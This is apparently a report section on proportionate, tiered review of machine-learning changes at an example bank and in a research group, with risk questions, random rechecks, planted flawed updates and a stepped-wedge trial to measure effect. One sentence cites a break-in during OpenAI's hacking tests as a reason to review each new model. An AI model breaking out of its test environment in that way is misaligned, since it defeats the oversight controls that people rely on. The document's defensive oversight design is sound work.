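Frontier labs designed their gates for a few dangerous models a year. Most companies instead have many changes to review, most of them harmless, and very few reviewers. Suppose the bank from the earlier examples has 12 machine learning teams, which together make 60 changes a month to their models, data and connected software. If a full review takes a security and safety specialist 16 hours, reviewing every change would take 960 hours a month, more than six people's full-time work.

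The bank can instead sort changes into tiers by risk and give each tier a different review.

| Tier | Changes a month | Review | Hours per change | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 | Self-check by the engineer | 0.25 | 11.25 |
| Medium | 12 | Trained colleague from another team | 2 | 24 |
| High | 3 | Specialist | 16 | 48 |
| Total | 60 | | | 83.25 |

This takes about 83 hours, less than a tenth of the time. One specialist could do the high-risk reviews in about a third of a working month, leaving enough slack to keep waits short. If each team has one trained colleague, that person spends about two hours a month on medium-risk reviews, a small part of the time a security champion usually gets.

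Refreshing a sales forecast with another month of data from the same internal source might be a low-risk change. The engineer spends 15 minutes confirming that the data has a recorded source, scanning the script for passwords, running the usual tests and making sure the old version can be restored. Moving the customer assistant to a supplier's new language model would be medium risk. The colleague reads the plan, reruns the security and fairness tests, and tries a few known attacks.

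Letting the assistant block customers' bank cards would be high risk. The specialist could spend half a day working out who might abuse this, a day attacking a test version, and another half day checking how it treats different customers and writing up a decision.

### Sorting the changes

The engineer proposing a change answers seven questions. A yes to any of the first four makes it high risk:

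- Will the model be able to do something new, such as move money, send messages, run code or reach the internet?
- Will people outside the bank be able to send it input or see its output for the first time?
- Will the model or the team gain access to more sensitive data?
- Does the change remove or weaken a filter, limit, log or monitor?

Otherwise, a yes to any of these makes it medium risk:

- Does it bring in a new source of training data, or a new model or version from a supplier?
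- Does it alter the model's standing instructions, what it remembers or looks up, or how it passes on tasks?
- Could it change decisions about individual customers, or make the system work worse for some of them?

An answer of "don't know" counts as yes. The engineer also has to consider everything the team has changed since its last full review, because otherwise the team could split one high-risk change into several that look harmless.

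*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes similar tiers for agents that modify themselves. It rates access to sensitive data and permission to act externally as high risk, and changes to memory or task routing as medium. Its example of low risk is a change of wording, which seems too lenient for a language model's standing instructions, because one new sentence can affect its answers to every customer.

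The questions leave out the size of a change because size can be a misleading sign of risk. Adams and colleagues note that Meta's AI reviewer can approve large but trivial edits that simpler checks might flag. One line that opens a route to the internet deserves far more attention than the removal of a thousand lines of unused code.

The questions are factual because people who want a quick approval judge their own risk poorly. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the Royal Bank of Canada, where staff requesting a technology change filled in a risk questionnaire. People who understood the scoring could shape their answers to lower their score. The questionnaire identified only about 20% of the changes that later caused major incidents. A statistical model that used company records, such as how many other systems depended on an application and what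 had gone wrong before, identified 22 of 35, or 63%.

That is a large improvement, but the model also flagged 18 of the 168 lower-risk changes in the test. Major incidents are much rarer in practice than in that test. If a bank made 100,000 changes a year, the same error rate would produce more than 10,000 false alarms. The Royal Bank of Canada recorded only about 33 changes a year that caused major incidents. *Learning from Change* (2026) found the same weakness in its own models for a regulated company and suggests having experts quickly dismiss obvious false alarms.

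With 60 changes a month, the bank in the example has too little history to train a model like this. It can still fill in some answers automatically from its records of permissions, data sources and suppliers, so fewer answers are open to wishful thinking.

When a case is unclear, the bank should choose the higher tier. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at the streaming service Prime Video, takes this approach because missing a risky change is worse than sending a safe one to a human. Its tool flags changes but doesn't block them. If the bank mistakenly treats a medium-risk change as high risk, it wastes 14 hours, which is manageable once or twice a month.

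### Who does each step?

Every step needs one named person responsible for it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes an experiment at Meta with 12,500 authors of code changes. When a change had only a group assigned to review it, the company picked one of the top three experts at random. This cut the time changes spent in review by 11.6%. Reviewers didn't spend significantly less time on each review, so the saving seems to have come from less waiting for somebody to volunteer.

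| Step | Owner | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the questions and do the self-check | Engineer making the change | Before the change goes live |
| Medium-risk review | Next trained colleague on a rota | Two working days |
| High-risk review | Specialist, with a named deputy | Ten working days |
| Fix a flaw | Engineer making the change, as a task in the team's plan | Set by the reviewer |
| Settle a disagreement | Head of security | Two working days |
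| Recheck low-risk changes | Specialist | Monthly |

Teams will sometimes think a reviewer has put a change in the wrong tier or asked for too much. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes how Meta handles this during code freezes, when it restricts changes. The company blocks a change if its predicted risk is too high. The developer can revise the change to lower the risk, wait until the freeze ends, or ask managers for an exception by giving one of a set of standard reasons.

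The bank could offer the same three choices, but exceptions should go to the head of security, not to a product manager. The change stays in the higher tier until the head of security decides, and the team and the reviewer write down their reasons. If the head of security keeps siding with teams on the same question, the question is probably badly worded and the bank should rewrite it.

### Random rechecks of the low tier

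A risky change is easiest to hide in the low tier, so each month the specialist picks five of the 45 low-risk changes at random and spends an hour on each, checking the answers against the code, data and permissions. These checks raise the total to about 88 hours a month.

If a team understates the risk of one change every month, and each of those changes has a one-in-nine chance of being rechecked, the specialist has about a 51% chance of catching the team at least once in six months and a 76% chance in a year. This is slow, but after each discovery the bank can also recheck the team's next ten low-risk changes. If the mistake was honest, the bank should make the question clearer. A team that repeats the mistake could lose the right to use the self-check for a few months.

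The rechecks also show how well the sorting works overall. If six of the 60 low-risk changes rechecked in a year belonged in a higher tier, the bank can estimate that about 10% of all its low-risk changes do, which it can't learn from the forms alone.

### How a research group would differ

A research group can't wait for a review of every small experiment, so it needs approval for a class of experiments. The application could read: "We will adapt models no more capable than our current one, using two approved datasets, in an environment without internet access, until the end of March." Researchers can then run as many experiments as they like within those limits.

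The class of experiments has to be narrow enough for the reviewer to describe the worst harm one could plausibly cause, so "language model research" would be too broad.

Three kinds of change end the approval and require a new review:

- **Capability:** the group starts using a stronger model, or its model does much better than expected on a test of a dangerous skill such as hacking.
- **Tools:** the model can run code, use an account or give tasks to other agents for the first time.
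- **Network access:** the experiment can reach the internet or another internal system, even through something as ordinary as a service that supplies software packages.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code of practice, works in a similar way. Companies set trigger points for lighter evaluations, based on factors such as training compute, who can use the model, or what it can do. They then assess the model more broadly or deeply if the results call for it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) also recommends starting with cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions, since a model that fails those may not need expensive ones.

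The group's standard computing environment should enforce these limits where possible, by blocking any run that exceeds them and opening a request for review.

Meta's automated code review suggests further conditions. Adams and colleagues report that a set of AI instructions for one type of edit must have a 60-day record with no production incidents and few reversals before its changes can skip human review. Meta also limits how many changes each set can make per day and can pause any set that causes problems. It will block a set with a history of reversals even if it lets another set that produces identical edits continue.

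A good record is weaker evidence in research because it describes what earlier models did. Given the break-in during OpenAI's hacking tests, it seems wise to require a review for each new model, no matter how many earlier experiments went well.

### Starting the teams in random order

If the bank introduced all this everywhere on the same day, any improvement in security might come from something else that happened at the same time, such as a new supplier's model or a slow month. Starting with volunteers would also give misleading results, as it can with security champions.

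A better method is a **stepped-wedge trial**, in which groups switch to the new process one after another in random order. The bank draws lots to divide the 12 teams into three groups of four.

| Months | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Old process | Old process | Old process |
| 3–4 | New process | Old process | Old process |
| 5–6 | New process | New process | Old process |
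| 7–8 | New process | New process | New process |

The most useful comparisons are between teams in the same months. In months 3 and 4, the bank compares group A with groups B and C, and in months 5 and 6 it compares A and B with C. If a new supplier's model arrives in month 5 and makes everyone's work safer, it affects both sides of the comparison. The first two months are a baseline that shows how the groups differed at the start. *Auditable DevOps Automation via VSM and GQM* (2026), a plan for studying automation in software teams, also calls for a baseline of 8 to 12 weeks.

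*Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) says that most technology companies already use this design when they release a product feature in phases. The design also avoids some of the awkwardness of withholding a protection that might help. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that researchers shouldn't delay something they already believe works just to measure it, but that the design is reasonable if a phased start is unavoidable. One specialist can't train 12 teams at once, so most of them would have to wait anyway.

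To keep waiting teams from learning the new process early, the bank should train reviewers only when their own team starts, and have them review only teams that have also started.

In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues tested a comparable process, a surgical checklist, in this way. They introduced it in five specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, in random order, three to four weeks apart. The share of operations with complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

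The second figure covers only operations in which staff used every part of the checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, criticises the trial for leaving out about a quarter of the operations. The reasons staff skipped the checklist may have biased the result, since surgeons might, for example, skip it in the most urgent cases. When Haugen and colleagues included every operation, complications fell by 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4. The bank should likewise count every change a team makes after it starts, including those that avoided review.

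The trial also compared different mixes of operations, and the bank could easily have a similar problem. Orthopaedics started using the checklist first, so it made up 55% of the operations with the checklist but only 33% of those without it. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this and for changes over time, and the benefit remained. Still, the trial had only five groups, so the result is less certain than one might expect from thousands of operations.

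### What to measure

The number of completed review forms is easy to collect and can be a badly misleading measure, because it nearly always looks good. For *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (2024), Facey, Baxter and colleagues watched 51 operations at a large Canadian hospital that had to report how often its teams used the surgical checklist. Nurses often ticked every box before the operation began. Teams rarely held the discussion that was supposed to happen at the end, but the box for it was always ticked.

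The nurses had good reasons to record missing steps as done. Managers wanted every chart complete, nurses were told weeks later that an empty box was their error, and many thought the system would accept only "yes". They also had little power to make surgeons carry out the missing step. If a bank's release software won't proceed until an engineer ticks "security check done", engineers may likewise tick it when no check has been done.

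It would learn more from four other measures.

The bank counts how many deliberately flawed updates each team stops. Before the trial, the specialist prepares 144 of these updates, enough for each team to receive three in every two-month period, and leaves out any flaws that appear in the training material. One update might be a dataset with no recorded source, and another a script that gives the model permission to change customer records. Teams receive them as ordinary proposals to update shared data or software. The specialist assigns them at random so that the difficult ones don't all arrive in the same months.

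The release system must block these updates from going live even if a team accepts them. Managers should tell all teams that tests will take place, without saying when. With three planted flaws for about every ten real changes, people will be more alert than usual, so the bank will probably catch more flaws during the trial than it normally would.

**Time to fix** runs from the discovery of a flaw to its repair. The bank has to include flaws that are still open, or a team that fixes the easy ones and abandons the rest will look fast.

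**Delay.** The bank measures the time from when a change is ready to when it goes live, both in teams that have started the review process and in teams still waiting to start. It should look at the slowest tenth of changes as well as the typical one, because a few very long waits may drive people to avoid the process.

**Bypasses.** Each month, someone compares the log of what went live with the record of reviews to find changes that have no matching review. Teams still waiting to start have no new review to bypass, so this measure can only show whether bypasses increase after a team starts. It also helps explain the other measures. If delay falls while bypasses rise, the process may be faster only because the difficult changes no longer go through it.

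Most of these figures can come from records the bank already keeps. The Norwegian hospitals also used routine data, and they didn't tell clinicians which outcomes the researchers would count. This made it harder to improve the numbers without improving care.

### What 12 teams can reveal

The bank can't judge the process by real break-ins, because it may have only one or two a year. Even the planted flaws give it fairly little data, since each group receives 36 in months 3 to 6, when some teams have started the process and others are waiting. The table assumes that waiting teams catch 30% of the flaws, and shows the chance that the trial would detect an improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance.

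| Share caught under the new process | Chance of detecting the improvement |
|---|---|
| 40% | 13% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 94% |

Even if the process doubled the share of flaws caught, the trial would have only a 72% chance of showing that it works. The real chance is somewhat lower, because the calculation treats the flaws as independent, but a team careful enough to catch one flaw is more likely to catch the other two.

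Barker, D'Este and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum number of clusters and comparison of analysis methods*, found similar limits in simulations of thousands of trials with three starting dates. With 18 groups and ten observations from each per period, the method they recommend had only about a 65% to 72% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, even when the groups were very alike. They advise having at least two groups begin at each step, which the bank's plan does. Every method they compared gave biased results if it ignored a real trend over time.

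A disappointing result therefore wouldn't prove that the process had failed. If teams using the process caught 45% of the flaws and teams still waiting to start caught 30%, the true difference could plausibly range from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 38. The bank should report that whole range. IMPACT Collaboratory's *IMPACT authors provide insights into methodology* (2024) describes a review of 61 stepped-wedge trials with two to six groups. Few of the trial reports included a reason for having so few groups or an acknowledgment that the results were preliminary.

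The bank could extend the trial, or run it jointly with other companies that use the same tiers and planted flaws. It shouldn't check the results every month and stop as soon as they look good, because each additional check makes it more likely that a chance result will be mistaken for success.

The company should also decide in advance how it will respond to each result. For example, it might keep the process if the share of flaws that teams catch is at least 15 percentage points higher and the typical delay grows by less than a day. If the gain is smaller but the delay is acceptable, it could continue and collect more data. If people bypass the process more often each month, it should find out which step they are avoiding before adding more checks.
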